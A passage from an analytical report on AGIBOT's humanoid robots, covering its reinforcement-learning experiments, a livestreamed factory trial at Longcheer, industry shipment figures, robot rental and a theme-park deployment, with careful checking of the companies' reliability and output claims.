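The starting point was π0, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence. π0 creates movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. During training, software mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε to get (1 − α)A + αε, where α is the share of noise. The network learns to predict ε − A, the direction from the movement towards the noise. To create a new movement, it starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues used the design of π0's successor,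 π0.5. Both experiments are therefore evidence about AGIBOT's robots and training methods, but not about its GO models.

The researchers trained π0 separately for each of five tasks. They began with demonstrations and then added human corrections. In the last stage, the robots practised without corrections, and operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

In this last stage, the software used failed attempts to choose which parts of successful ones the model should practise. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched recent successful attempts by all the robots for the ten most similar passages. The model trained on those passages more often and never copied the failed movement itself. If one robot let the lid of a box fall over, for example, the model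 would practise with recordings in which other robots had put the lid on correctly.

| Task | After demonstrations | After corrections | After robots' own practice | People using teleoperation | Robots in last stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 16 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% | 16 |
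| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 32 |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 96 |

Demonstrations alone were almost useless for teaching the robot to pack a phone, a task with ten scored steps. The robot must put a manual, cable, charger, case and phone in the right places and close the lid. After the last stage of training, it succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts.

The six human operators were controlling a robot, which is much harder than packing a box by hand. On the phone task, the worst succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the best in 19 of 20. The final model did better than the average operator and slightly better than the two best, but the experiment didn't compare it with people packing by hand.

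More robots generally produced better results. On the phone task, the success rate was 51% after practice with four robots, 87% with 16 and 98% with 96. It had been 79% before this stage, so practice with four or eight robots lowered it. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger groups also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using many different robots from the benefit of having more attempts to learn from.

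Searching for passages similar to the failures helped. With 16 robots, the success rate fell from 87% to 64% when the researchers turned this search off and trained the model on all successful recordings equally.

The comparison with other training methods is less convincing. The new method reached 98% on the phone task, against 75% for RECAP and 85% for RLT, which trains on a single robot. But the 96-robot run produced 9,834 attempts, while RECAP had 458 newly collected ones and RLT about 40. The researchers also ran RECAP for only one round, although its designers had used several. With 16 robots, the new method reached 87%, two points more than RLT reached with one. RLT needed a person to intervene in about 40% of its training data, so the new method's clearest advantage is that it can use many robots without a skilled operator for each.

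### Newer datasets, models and simulators

AGIBOT began releasing another dataset, AGIBOT WORLD 2026, in April 2026 and plans five phases, each for a different area of research. Operators recorded the data with G2s in homes, businesses and other real settings. They adapted how they did each task to the situation instead of following a script. The recordings include forces as well as movements, and the first phase contains hundreds of hours of demonstrations.

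The third phase, from 31 August, supports reinforcement learning. TMTPost's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD第三期强化学习数据集，首批开放超1.1万条交互轨迹* reports 11,430 recordings of 14 tasks, such as plugging in a network cable and unlocking a door with a key, and more than 98,000 labels for moments such as an error or a success. Ziniu News's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026) lists three kinds of recording: demonstrations, attempts by a robot on its own, and attempts in which a person took over. An outside laboratory could use these recordings to develop methods like those of Wang and colleagues without owning a fleet of robots, though it would still need a robot to test the result.

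AGIBOT unveiled GO-2, the successor to GO-1, on 9 April 2026. The new model adds an "action chain-of-thought", an intermediate plan made of rough movements instead of words. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026), GO-2 is meant to close the gap between what a robot plans and what it does. AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* reported that the model had learned from tens of thousands of hours of data and set records on several benchmarks, and that two academic conferences, CVPR and ACL, had accepted papers on its main techniques. Acceptance means that reviewers found the research sound and interesting, but reviewers don't test whether a model works in a factory.

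AGIBOT has released GO-3 only as a preview. At the April conference, it promised the model for the third quarter of 2026, with tens to a hundred times as much data as GO-2. Yao Maoqing presented GO-3 Preview on 29 October, about a month late, and the company promised to make the model fully open-source by the end of the year, according to Eastmoney's *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026). Its design, called WRAM, uses one model to understand a task, predict what will happen and generate movements, according to CFi's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026).

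The prediction part comes from a separate line of AGIBOT research on world models, which predict how a scene will develop. *Genie Envisioner* (2025) introduced a world model that generates video and was trained on about 3,000 hours of AGIBOT's robot recordings. AGIBOT announced a successor, GE-2, in April 2026. If a world model is accurate, developers can use it to test a movement before a real robot makes it. But a generated video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, for example by showing a firm grip where a real object would slip.

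Genie Sim 3.0 is a more conventional simulator. It calculates the scene, sends images and joint positions to the model under test, and carries out the commands the model returns. It stops when the robot completes the task or runs out of time. According to *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), the simulator can simulate both the G1 and the G2 and works with models from several developers, including π0.5 and GO-1. AGIBOT also published more than 10,000 hours of simulated data covering over 200 tasks, about three times as many hours as its 2025 real-world dataset.

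A simulator can repeat a test thousands of times while changing one condition, which would take months with real robots. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) describes 78 simulated tasks that test, among other things, whether a model picks the object named in the instruction, interprets spatial relations correctly, and still works when the lighting or camera position changes. The benchmark also records the step at which an attempt failed. These tests are good for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but they are poorer evidence of how often a G2 will succeed in a factory, because bending cables, friction and worn parts are hard to simulate. In an April release, AGIBOT described the transfer from its simulator to real robots as "near-perfect" but gave no figure.

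### How independent the tests are

All three papers with the real-robot results above have AGIBOT staff among their authors. The 96-robot experiment depended least on the company, since Chao Yu of Tsinghua led it and another Tsinghua researcher provided the site, but Yao Maoqing was one of its two corresponding authors and AGIBOT employees helped with the testing.

Many outside groups have worked with AGIBOT's data and tasks through its competitions. AGIBOT and the research group OpenDriveLab organised the first AgiBot World Challenge, held at the IROS robotics conference in October 2025. It had one track for handling objects and another for world models. According to AGIBOT, the challenge attracted 431 teams from 23 countries and regions and offered up to US$560,000 in prizes.

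A competition like this compares models more fairly than a company's own paper does, because each team prepares its own entry. In their experiment, Yu and colleagues adapted and ran the rival methods themselves. But AGIBOT helped to set the competition's tasks, and the top-ranked entry may still not be good enough for a job. An independent test of the G2 would need an outside group to choose the task, train the robot by AGIBOT's published method and count every failure.

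### From the laboratory to a production line

A small failure rate at each step becomes a larger one over a task with many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps in a row 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so almost one attempt in ten fails.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for ten steps | Failures in 3,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
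| 99% | 90.4% | 287 |
| 99.8% | 98.0% | 59 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 30 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 3 |

In a task with many steps, such as phone packing, a small improvement in the success rate of each step can greatly raise the success rate of the whole task. Assuming ten equally difficult steps, the 1.7% success rate after demonstrations corresponds to about 66% per step, the 79.2% after corrections to 97.7%, and the final 98.3% to 99.8%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and the rules allowed a robot to repeat some failed grasps, so the per-step figures are only averages.

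The last column uses 3,000 attempts because that is roughly the number of tablets per shift that AGIBOT reported for its robots at Longcheer. A 98.3% success rate would mean 50 failures in 3,000 attempts, or about one every ten minutes of an eight-hour shift. Whether a factory could accept this depends on the consequences of each failure. If the robot detects that it has missed a part and picks it up again, the delay is a few seconds, but if it jams a machine or scratches a screen, someone has to stop the line or throw the product away.

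A test of 120 attempts is also too small to establish the reliability a factory needs. With 118 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99.5%, so the true failure rate could be from one in 17 to one in 200. Showing with the same confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

Speed is another difference. The G2 took two to three minutes to pack one phone. At two and a half minutes each, a robot would pack 192 phones in an eight-hour shift, so a factory would need 16 robots to pack 3,000 in a shift. These figures leave out the time an operator in the laboratory spent putting everything back in its place between attempts. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any one time during the training run, mainly because of these resets. A production line would need a reliable supply of parts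 in known positions, or a robot that could handle misplaced parts.

Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults in about 660 robot-hours, or one for every 22 hours that a robot worked. At that rate, a group of eight robots would have a fault about every two and three-quarter hours. Nineteen faults began with computers or the network, and a factory could avoid some of these by running the AI on the robot. Nine came from the hardware, including joints, batteries and sensors. The faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, which would be a good result for a new machine, but one hardware fault took 72 minutes to resolve. On a line without a spare robot or a buffer of unfinished products, everything after that robot would have had to wait.

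The results also varied between robots. During the 96-robot run, two of the G2s succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, although all shared the same continually updated model. Small differences in calibration, cameras or table layout might explain this. The final test used only two robots, both of which did well, so it doesn't show how many other G2s would do the same.

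## The live-streamed factory trial at Longcheer

At Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang, eight G2s performed 64,828 tasks in six days, from 23 to 28 June 2026, while AGIBOT broadcast the work live. By comparison, the largest laboratory experiment with G2s tested each trained model 120 times. The factory trial is good evidence that the robots can keep doing one job on a customer's production line, but AGIBOT counted the successes and failures itself.

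### Loading and unloading test machines

People still do the earlier stages of tablet production at the plant. In the testing section at the end of the line, a G2 moves each tablet from the conveyor to a test machine's fixture and back, and sets the defective ones apart for a person to collect. Zhu Chengxiang, who visited the plant on the first day of the livestream, describes this testing work in National Business Daily's *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (2026).

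The robots load and unload the test machines, although Zhang wrote that they "inspected" the tablets. The machine determines whether a tablet passes and sends the result to the robot. Ziniu News's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) lists four tests in this section of the line. Multimedia integrated testing (MMIT) covers the tablet's multimedia functions, a second test covers its sound, a third measures unwanted radio emissions, and a fourth checks its wireless signal.

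The robot uses a camera near its gripper to find tablets and fixtures by reading QR codes on the line and on the test machines. Zhang Long, deputy general manager of Longcheer's robotics department, told Zhu that this gives only a rough position, because the camera's resolution is about 640 by 860 pixels. The robot completes the movement by touch. A six-axis sensor measures how hard the tablet pushes and twists against the gripper, and software trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the movement. If the tablet isn't sitting properly, the robot lifts it out and tries again.

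The codes make this easier than finding a tablet on a cluttered table, but adding them to a production line costs little. The G2 needs a fresh battery every four hours unless it runs on mains power.

### From a secondary line to the main line

The G2 started on a secondary line in Nanchang in December 2025. Ziniu News reported that it joined the main line on 16 March 2026, and Gasgoo reported that eight robots covered the whole testing section by May.

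Between December and the end of the livestream, engineers from both companies found and fixed about 60 problems, or roughly two a week. For example, Zhang says some robots collided because their sensors gave false readings, and some commands got lost because the robots and the factory's equipment used incompatible communication rules. A laboratory test of grasping would probably not reveal the lost commands.

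Ziniu News reported that the G2 had run stably for 105 days by 28 June, which is the number of calendar days since 16 March. In mid-April AGIBOT said it had operated for a total of just over 140 hours. That is less than five hours a day over the first 30 days, or about half a shift. Yao Maoqing said the livestream showed what the robots had been doing every day since March. That can't be true of the first month unless the 140 hours left out much of their work.

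### The eight-hour livestream in April

AGIBOT (2026) announced the project on 14 April and broadcast a single G2 working at the factory for eight hours that day. Reports of the result differ. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) says the robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error. Yi's report for Xinhua, *Rare marathon livestream proves China's smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, gives a success rate above 99.5% and says there was "no major failure".

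A rate of 99.5% would allow 11 errors in 2,283 tasks. The two reports agree if "above 99.5%" includes 100%, but Yi's wording could also reflect minor errors that were left out of the other count. Even a perfect run of this length is limited evidence, because a robot that failed once in about 760 tasks would still have a 5% chance of completing all 2,283.

The reported speeds are also hard to reconcile. AGIBOT said that one operation took 18 to 20 seconds and that the robot handled 310 tablets an hour. At one tablet per operation, it could handle only 180 to 200 an hour. The G2 has two arms, so it may have moved two tablets in some operations, or 310 may be the output of a station with more than one robot, though Yi attributes it to the robot in the broadcast.

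AGIBOT planned to expand the deployment to 100 robots by the third quarter of 2026. At the end of June it had eight on the tablet line and had just delivered a ninth to the factory. In November it announced a new job for the G2 there, but ITHome's *智元：精灵 G2 机器人在龙旗科技产线正式承担喇叭 BOX 安装任务并实现并线生产* (2026) didn't include the number of robots on the line.

### The results in June

AGIBOT (2026) announced the dates of the six-day livestream in advance, on 5 June, so it could not pick six good days afterwards. AGIBOT (2026) published the totals on 29 June. The last column of the table is calculated from these totals, assuming that all eight robots worked throughout.

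| Measure | Six-day total | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating time | more than 64 hours | about 10 hours 40 minutes a day |
| Tablets (line output) | 17,625 | about 275 an hour |
| Tasks | 64,828 | about 127 per robot per hour |
| Task success rate | 99.99% | about six failed tasks |

Ziniu News described the 17,625 as operations, but AGIBOT listed tasks separately and called the 17,625 the line's output. A robot has to load and unload the same tablet for each test, so one tablet can account for several tasks. The line averaged 3.7 tasks per tablet. If robots had handled every tablet in all four tests, there would have been 70,500 tasks, about 9% more than AGIBOT reported. Some tablets may have left the line after failing an early test, or people may have done some of the loading.

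Dividing the number of tablets by the number of robots therefore understates how fast the robots worked. Over the 66 hours of scheduled broadcasting, the line produced about 33 tablets per robot per hour, or one every 108 seconds, but each robot performed a task about every 28 seconds.

### Two stacked tablets

The one failure that Zhang describes in detail began when a robot lost communication with a test machine. This interrupted the testing cycle, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. At the line's average pace, about nine tablets would have passed in that time. Overall production was hardly affected, probably because other robots and stations could take over.

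The fault resembles the communication problems the engineers had been fixing since December. It is also consistent with the results of the 96-robot experiment, where computers and the network caused more faults than the robots' hardware did.

According to Zhang, the incident briefly reduced the success rate to about 99.96%. On the first day the robots handled 3,086 units with no failures, according to company data cited by Gao Ya (2026) in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*. Two failures in about 5,000 tablets would give 99.96%, and the line would have reached 5,000 during the second day. The same two failures in 17,625 tablets give 99.99%. AGIBOT may therefore have counted only the two stacked tablets as failures in its headline success rate.

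But AGIBOT called the 99.99% a *task* success rate. Across all 64,828 tasks, that would mean four to nine failures, depending on rounding, at least two of which Zhang doesn't describe. At 3.7 tasks per tablet, about 99.96% of tablets would then get through without a failure, or all but about one in 2,700.

### How reliable the robots are

Two failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Suppose each tablet has the same small chance p of a failure, independent of the others. The expected number of failures in 17,625 tablets is then 17,625 × p. If that number were 0.24, the chance of two or more failures would be only 2.5%. If it were 7.2, the chance of two or fewer would also be 2.5%. Dividing 0.24 and 7.2 by 17,625 gives a 95% confidence interval for p of about 0.001% to 0.04%.

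At about 3,000 tablets a shift, the lower limit would mean one failure every 24 shifts and the upper limit more than one per shift. A production manager would plan very differently for these two cases.

The true uncertainty is larger still, because one fault caused both tablets to fail. Factory managers also care about how often someone has to walk over and help. If there was only one such interruption in 64 hours, the average time between interruptions could be anywhere from 11 to about 2,500 hours. Six days is long for a public demonstration, but too short to establish how a robot will perform over a year.

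The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The robot can lift out a badly placed tablet and put it down again, and a task that succeeds on the second try presumably counts as a success. That is reasonable for a factory, but AGIBOT's closing statement doesn't define a successful task or give the number of retries, so the 99.99% figure is little evidence of how often the first attempt worked.

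Eight G2s would have had about 23 faults in 64 hours at the fault rate of the 96-robot experiment. The factory robots had been through months of debugging and had a simpler job, so they may well have been far more reliable. AGIBOT may also have left out short faults that didn't cause a task to fail.

### Pace and cost compared with people

Yi reported that 310 tablets an hour matched the output of two human stations. At that rate, one person at a station would handle about 155 an hour, or one every 23 seconds. In June the eight robots together performed about 1,010 tasks an hour, about as many as six or seven people would do at that pace.

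The comparison is rough because some of the tests may take longer than the one in April, and the robots had to follow the speed of the line, so they may have spent time waiting for tablets. The result is consistent with what Longcheer's Li Long told Zhang, that matching the pace of human workers while staying highly reliable was "the key problem we still need to solve". It is harder to reconcile with AGIBOT's claim in April (AGIBOT, 2026) that one G2 can replace several manual processes.

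At the price implied by Longcheer's framework order, eight robots would cost at least 1.6 million yuan, or roughly 250,000 yuan for each worker's job they cover on one shift. Using them for a second shift would halve the cost per job. Whether the robots save money depends on wages, maintenance and support engineers, and AGIBOT's statements on the trial include none of these costs.

### Conflicting reports of the hours and the success rate

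The livestream followed the factory's working hours, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. each day, Securities Times reported on the first day. That makes 66 hours over six days. The robots worked slightly less, since AGIBOT's total was a little over 64 hours and Gao Ya gives 10 hours and 13 minutes for the first day.

China Daily described the trial as "continuous 24/7 prototype validation", which would have taken 144 hours. That description is wrong and probably comes from AGIBOT's claim in April that the system "supports" 24/7 operation. The June livestream didn't test whether the robots can work through the night.

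On 28 June, AGIBOT wrote that it had completed "approximately 100 cumulative hours" of livestreamed factory work. The final total published the next day, 64 hours, is the better figure because it fits the broadcast schedule. No obvious way of counting produces 100. Adding April's eight hours to the 64 gives about 72, and adding up the hours of all eight robots gives more than 500.

Neither claim of 100% success contradicts the 99.99% figure for the full six days. Gao Ya's figure covers only the first day. China Daily's measures how well the robots separate good tablets from defective ones, not how well they complete the whole task. The test machine identifies the defective tablets, so a robot only has to put each tablet in the right place.

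A release in July caused further confusion by combining results from different months. The table compares it with the April release.

| Measure | April | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to integrate the robots | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Output per shift | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |
| Downtime loss | below 4% | below 4% |
| Cumulative continuous operation | over 140 hours | more than 64 hours |

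AGIBOT attributed all the July figures to the tablet-testing line in Nanchang. The first three had already appeared in April, when the robots mainly worked at the multimedia test stations. Only the operating time was new, and it matches the June livestream. Cumulative operating time can't fall from 140 hours to 64, so the company must have replaced the earlier number without updating the others.

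The output figure still held in June, when the line averaged about 2,940 tablets a day. The downtime figure is less certain, because AGIBOT published it two months before the livestream and did not include downtime in its June totals. That figure, a loss of just under 4%, would be about 24 minutes in a ten-hour shift.

### Thirty-six hours, four months or two weeks

The 36 hours cover only a small part of installing the robots. AGIBOT's engineers first prepared the job in Genie Sim 3.0, the company's simulator, and CnTechPost reported that this cut on-site debugging from months to 36 hours. The whole project took four months from start to deployment. The 36 hours can't include the robots' time on the secondary line, from December to March.

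Yao told China Daily that the first workstation took about four months and that copying the setup to later ones took one or two weeks each. At that pace, adding three workstations one after another would take three to six weeks. This is consistent with the dates, as the robots were mainly doing one test in April and covered all four by May.

However, those later workstations needed much the same skill, and a robot that can already place a tablet in one fixture has less to learn when it moves to another. Li told Zhang that a robot still can't learn a new task by seeing it once, and that algorithm engineers have to train it for every new application. Two weeks is therefore a plausible estimate for another tablet-testing station, but it isn't a reliable guide to how long a job with different movements would take.

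### What viewers could check

AGIBOT said the broadcast was unedited and unrehearsed, and Ziniu News reported 20.45 million views. An audience of that size makes it harder to hide a stopped line or a dropped tablet. But viewers could not easily verify a success rate over tens of thousands of tasks, and AGIBOT's closing statement includes no error log. Longcheer confirmed that the robots were doing real production work. As a customer, it can judge them well, but it also owns shares in AGIBOT.

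The amount of human help is also unclear. Ziniu News reported that the robots did not need *continuous* human intervention, but that would also be true of a robot that needed help every hour. AGIBOT did not say how many times people intervened or how many engineers were on hand. It also did not say in its closing statement whether anyone could take over a robot by remote control. The stacked tablets show that the robots had at least some help.

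### Why Longcheer didn't just use robot arms

Longcheer already uses ordinary robot arms widely to test phones and tablets, which raises the question of whether it needs a G2. Zhang Long described the G2 to Zhu as a robot arm on an automatic vehicle, with a brain. He saw its mobility as an advantage over an ordinary arm, which stays in place. When orders fall, Longcheer could have robots do most of the work, and when orders rise, it could add people and send the robots wherever they are needed. Engineers can also train a new skill away from the line and send it to every robot over the network.

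Zhu asked whether a cheaper arm on a mobile base, with its own AI, could do the same. Ai Wen, a project director at AGIBOT, answered that future models will learn from recordings of people, and that an arm's shape and sensors differ too much from a person's for the arm to learn well from those recordings. He compared today's robot AI to GPT-1, an early and very limited language model. His answer gives a long-term reason to build humanoids, but it doesn't show that a humanoid is the cheaper way to load a test machine today.

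The livestream couldn't settle this either, because it included no robot arm for comparison. The G2 should have its main advantage when production changes. AGIBOT claimed in April that retraining for another product takes less than four hours and that a factory can reuse 95% of the equipment. In its closing statement, AGIBOT mentioned no change of tablet model during the six days and conceded that conventional automation works very well in fixed, highly standardised processes. Li told Yi in April that he expected robot arms and the new robots to complement each other.

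### Figure AI's package-sorting livestream

Some viewers compared the trial with a May 2026 livestream by the American company Figure AI, in which humanoids sorted packages at a pace of about one every three seconds. The robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in the first 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Figure had planned to run the livestream for eight hours, but it lasted about 200, three times as long as AGIBOT's.

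Figure held the demonstration at its own headquarters in San Jose, according to an online summary of Business Insider's report (May 2026). Figure could arrange the conveyor and packages to suit the robots, and a mistake did not delay a customer's production. At Longcheer, AGIBOT's robots had to exchange signals with another company's test machines and work beside its staff, so that trial is better evidence that a robot can fit into a factory. Figure's robots also worked at night, which makes its demonstration better evidence of endurance.

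Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the robots had run for more than 24 hours "without failure". But humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reported that Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, had pointed out visible errors. Some packages had their barcodes facing the wrong way, and a robot knocked one package off the belt. Adcock seems to have counted only breakdowns as failures. By that standard, the stacked tablets at Longcheer might not have counted as a failure either, because the robot was working again two minutes later. The two companies' success rates can't be compared unless both count mistakes the same way.

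### After the livestream

Li considers the consequences of a fault as important as its frequency. He told Zhang that dozens of people work on the same production line and that one malfunctioning robot can disrupt all of them. He wanted every problem to show up during the livestream, because each one the engineers found would bring large-scale use closer.

On 27 November AGIBOT announced that the G2 had begun fitting speaker units into products on Longcheer's line, ITHome reported. This is the robots' first assembly job there, and AGIBOT said the same machine could do it without custom modifications. Three days earlier, Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) had reported a plan to use dozens of G2s to load phone-testing machines at Lens Technology, which is closer to the work the robots were already doing.

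Fitting a speaker is a better test of the claim of versatility than working at another testing station would be. A badly fitted speaker may damage the product or cause a defect that appears only later, whereas a tablet placed badly in a fixture can be removed and reinserted. AGIBOT's announcement, as ITHome reported it, included no success rate, speed or training time for the new job.

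## Reports of where the robots are used

Factory jobs like the one at Longcheer account for a small share of humanoid robot shipments. Counterpoint Research broke down worldwide shipments for the first half of 2026, just over 22,000 robots, by use. The robot counts in the table are calculated from Counterpoint's percentages.

| Use | Share | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | above 60% | about 13,900 |
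| Service and guidance | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

The 13,900 assumes that Counterpoint used no other categories, which would make the top row 63%.

All makers together therefore shipped about 2,900 robots for manufacturing in six months. UBTECH, whose customers are mostly car and electronics manufacturers, shipped close to 1,000 humanoids in that time. If nearly all of them went to factories, AGIBOT and every other company combined shipped the remaining 1,900 or so.

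Smart Analytics Global's figures seem to contradict this. The firm's founder, Linda Sui, said that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to GDN Online (2026). That would be about 13,400 of the 19,100 robots the firm counted. TechRepublic took the figure as a sign that humanoids were moving from dancing to working in factories and warehouses.

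The two firms probably define "commercial" differently. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and warehousing categories add up to 37% of its total, or about 8,100 robots, which would still be only 43% of Smart Analytics Global's smaller total. Smart Analytics Global must therefore have counted more than 5,000 other robots as industrial or commercial, and Counterpoint must have put these under entertainment, data or research. The most likely candidates are robots that companies buy to hire out for trade shows, because whoever hires one is paying for a business service, even if the robot only dances.

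TechRepublic's article, however, contrasts AGIBOT's industrial and commercial customers with Unitree's sales for "research, education and performance", as if performances were a separate category. If so, the missing 5,000 robots, more than a quarter of the market, would all have to be collecting data. But IDC ranked data collection third in 2025, behind entertainment and research, according to CGTN. If that order still held, entertainment and research would each take more than a quarter too, and Smart Analytics Global's figure leaves less than 30% for the two combined. Some performing robots must therefore be in its 70%, so the figure can't be used to measure factory work.

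Neither firm has published a split for AGIBOT alone. Peng Zhihui told Qiao in December 2025 that entertainment and guided tours were still the most common uses of the company's robots. Half of its first 10,000 robots were small X models, and Counterpoint reports that companies in China widely rent out the X2 for performances.

### Rental

AGIBOT launched a rental platform, Qingtian Rent, on 22 December 2025. Customers use a small app inside WeChat to book robots for weddings, concerts, trade shows and other events. The platform already had more than 1,000 robots and 600 service providers in 50 cities, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China’s AgiBot Launches Robot Leasing Platform With Daily Rates Up to USD14,227*. Qingtian Rent is probably the business that Counterpoint calls Sharebot. AGIBOT wants other manufacturers to join the platform, so the 1,000 robots may not all be its own.

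The headline price of almost 100,000 yuan a day was for a "sports competition" package with two four-legged robots. A single four-legged robot for security patrols cost about 500 yuan a day, so most of the package price must have covered something other than the robots. Humanoids had rented for tens of thousands of yuan a day in early 2025, after Unitree's robots danced on television for Chinese New Year. By December, after makers increased production, the usual rate had fallen to 3,000 to 5,000 yuan.

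At those rates, a robot that cost 200,000 yuan, about AGIBOT's average revenue per robot, would need 40 to 67 days of hire to earn back its price. Transport, repairs and an operator would lengthen that time. A robot hired out one day a week would take nine to 15 months, and one hired out one day a month would take more than three years. The launch figures included the size of the fleet but not the number of days on hire, which matters more to the business.

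Qingtian Rent aimed to serve 400,000 customers in 2026. With 1,000 robots, each would have to serve more than one customer a day, so the company was planning for a much larger fleet. It also planned to start renting robots to factories during the year.

### Chimelong's theme park

The largest group of AGIBOT robots that reporters have seen at a customer's site is at Spaceship Park, an indoor theme park in Zhuhai owned by Chimelong Group. AGIBOT (2026) announced the agreement on 23 August, with plans for a robot circus, a parade and hotel services. On 24 September, more than 300 robots started work at over 100 places in the park. By early October there were more than 350, according to Ren (2026), in the Economic Observer's *人形机器人的长隆首秀*. Ren calls them all humanoids, but Yicai's *给机器人算“绩效”* (2026) describes a mixture of humanoids and robot dogs.

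Shen Siqi reported in Wallstreetcn's *智元2万台下线后，场景开始“造”机器人* that Chimelong bought the robots instead of renting them and signed a ten-year cooperation agreement. The robots work every day the park is open.

The project has not run smoothly. Xiong Yan, the AGIBOT co-president in charge of it, said there had been no major safety accident but that his team dealt with more than 100 pieces of feedback a day, according to China Newsweek's *300名“新员工”配保姆，历史罕见* (2026). The main difficulty is conversation, because a robot has to pick out one voice among music, announcements and dozens of other people, then decide whether the person is talking to it. Ren watched a robot guide get stuck when a child asked which of the park's porpoises were the little brother and sister.

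Other robots can do most but not all of a job. One writes calligraphy well but can't dip its brush in ink, so an employee dips it while the queue grows. Another raced visitors over an obstacle course but could not keep going all day, so AGIBOT now rotates three robots through that job. The number of robots on site is therefore higher than the number of jobs they fill.

Visitors liked the easy activities best, such as rock-paper-scissors, table tennis and a simple board game. Wen (2026) reported in *超300台机器人“上岗”长隆* that Wang Chuang of AGIBOT admitted its developers had not expected this. The preference should help sales, since AGIBOT's robots can already do these activities reliably. It also means that a robot's popularity at a theme park is weak evidence of its usefulness elsewhere.

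### How many people the park's robots need

China Newsweek reported online complaints from visitors that each robot had one or two human helpers. AGIBOT's figures are lower. Shen Siqi reported about one employee for every three robots at the opening, and Wang told Yicai in October that the project had started with one per robot and later moved to one for every three. AGIBOT sent more than 100 employees to the park, which is consistent with that later ratio. Chimelong's employees also work beside the robots, so visitors may have seen both companies' staff.

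AGIBOT wants one employee for every ten robots, and Wang gave the end of 2026 as the target. Xiong expected the current ratio to last several months and hoped eventually for one employee per 20 robots. Deng Taihua said at the opening that the park would have 1,000 robots by the end of the year. At one employee per ten robots, they would need 100 people, about as many as AGIBOT sent to look after the first 300.

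Whether Chimelong profits depends on factors that AGIBOT has listed without giving figures: the purchase price, network charges, computing, spare parts, maintenance and how many years a robot lasts. The benefit is just as hard to measure. Yicai reported that the robots had increased visitor numbers, but AGIBOT and Chimelong chose an opening date just before the Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays, the busiest weeks of the year. A fair comparison would use visitor numbers from the same weeks in 2025, or from after the novelty has worn off. Xiong said that AGIBOT will replace any robot's act when fewer people want to try it, so the company evidently expects some of the interest to fade.

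### Data collection and research

AGIBOT uses many of its own robots. Its data-collection site had 200 of them in May 2026, twice as many as in early 2025, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* in the newsletter Inside China's Machine. These robots work regularly, but they create jobs rather than replace workers, because each needs at least one person to control it and some tasks need a second to put the objects back.

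They also produce less data than the size of the site suggests. In June 2025 a reporter saw one workstation make about 200 recordings in a day, or 36 minutes of data at the average length of 10.7 seconds. But the whole site, with roughly 100 robots, had made about a million recordings in nine months. That is 37 per robot per day, or less than seven minutes of data. If a typical recording lasts 30 seconds, as AGIBOT's researchers have also written, the average is about 18 minutes. Much of the rest of the day presumably goes on scene changes, repairs and failed attempts.

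Public money pays for an important part of this market, but it is unclear how much of AGIBOT's sales it funds. The best figures come from its rival Leju's filing to list shares in Shenzhen. Leju sold 577 of its main humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan each, and buyers who wanted them for data collection provided 44.94% of that revenue, or about 80 million yuan. The named buyers include city-owned development companies and a state research institute. AGIBOT also sells to universities and state-owned companies, some of which collect data, but it sells far more robots for shows than Leju does, so its dependence on public buyers could be much lower.

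Public buyers matter because collecting data may not pay for itself. Inside China's Machine estimates that labour and robot wear cost 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour of recordings at the busy workstation's pace, and 4,000 to 4,800 yuan at the site's average pace. The data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The newsletter used Leju's robot price and assumed a robot lasts three years. With a 200,000-yuan robot, the lowest cost falls to about 570 yuan, but the cost at the average pace is still above 3,000 yuan.

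If these estimates are roughly right, data centres will keep buying robots only while governments subsidise them or while robot makers need the data for their own models. AGIBOT does need the data, and its subsidiary Maniformer sells data services to other robot companies, according to KrASIA's *What happens when a robotics company decides to build both a large*. But this demand differs from that of a factory that buys a robot to replace a worker and save a wage.

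### Shops, hotels and stations

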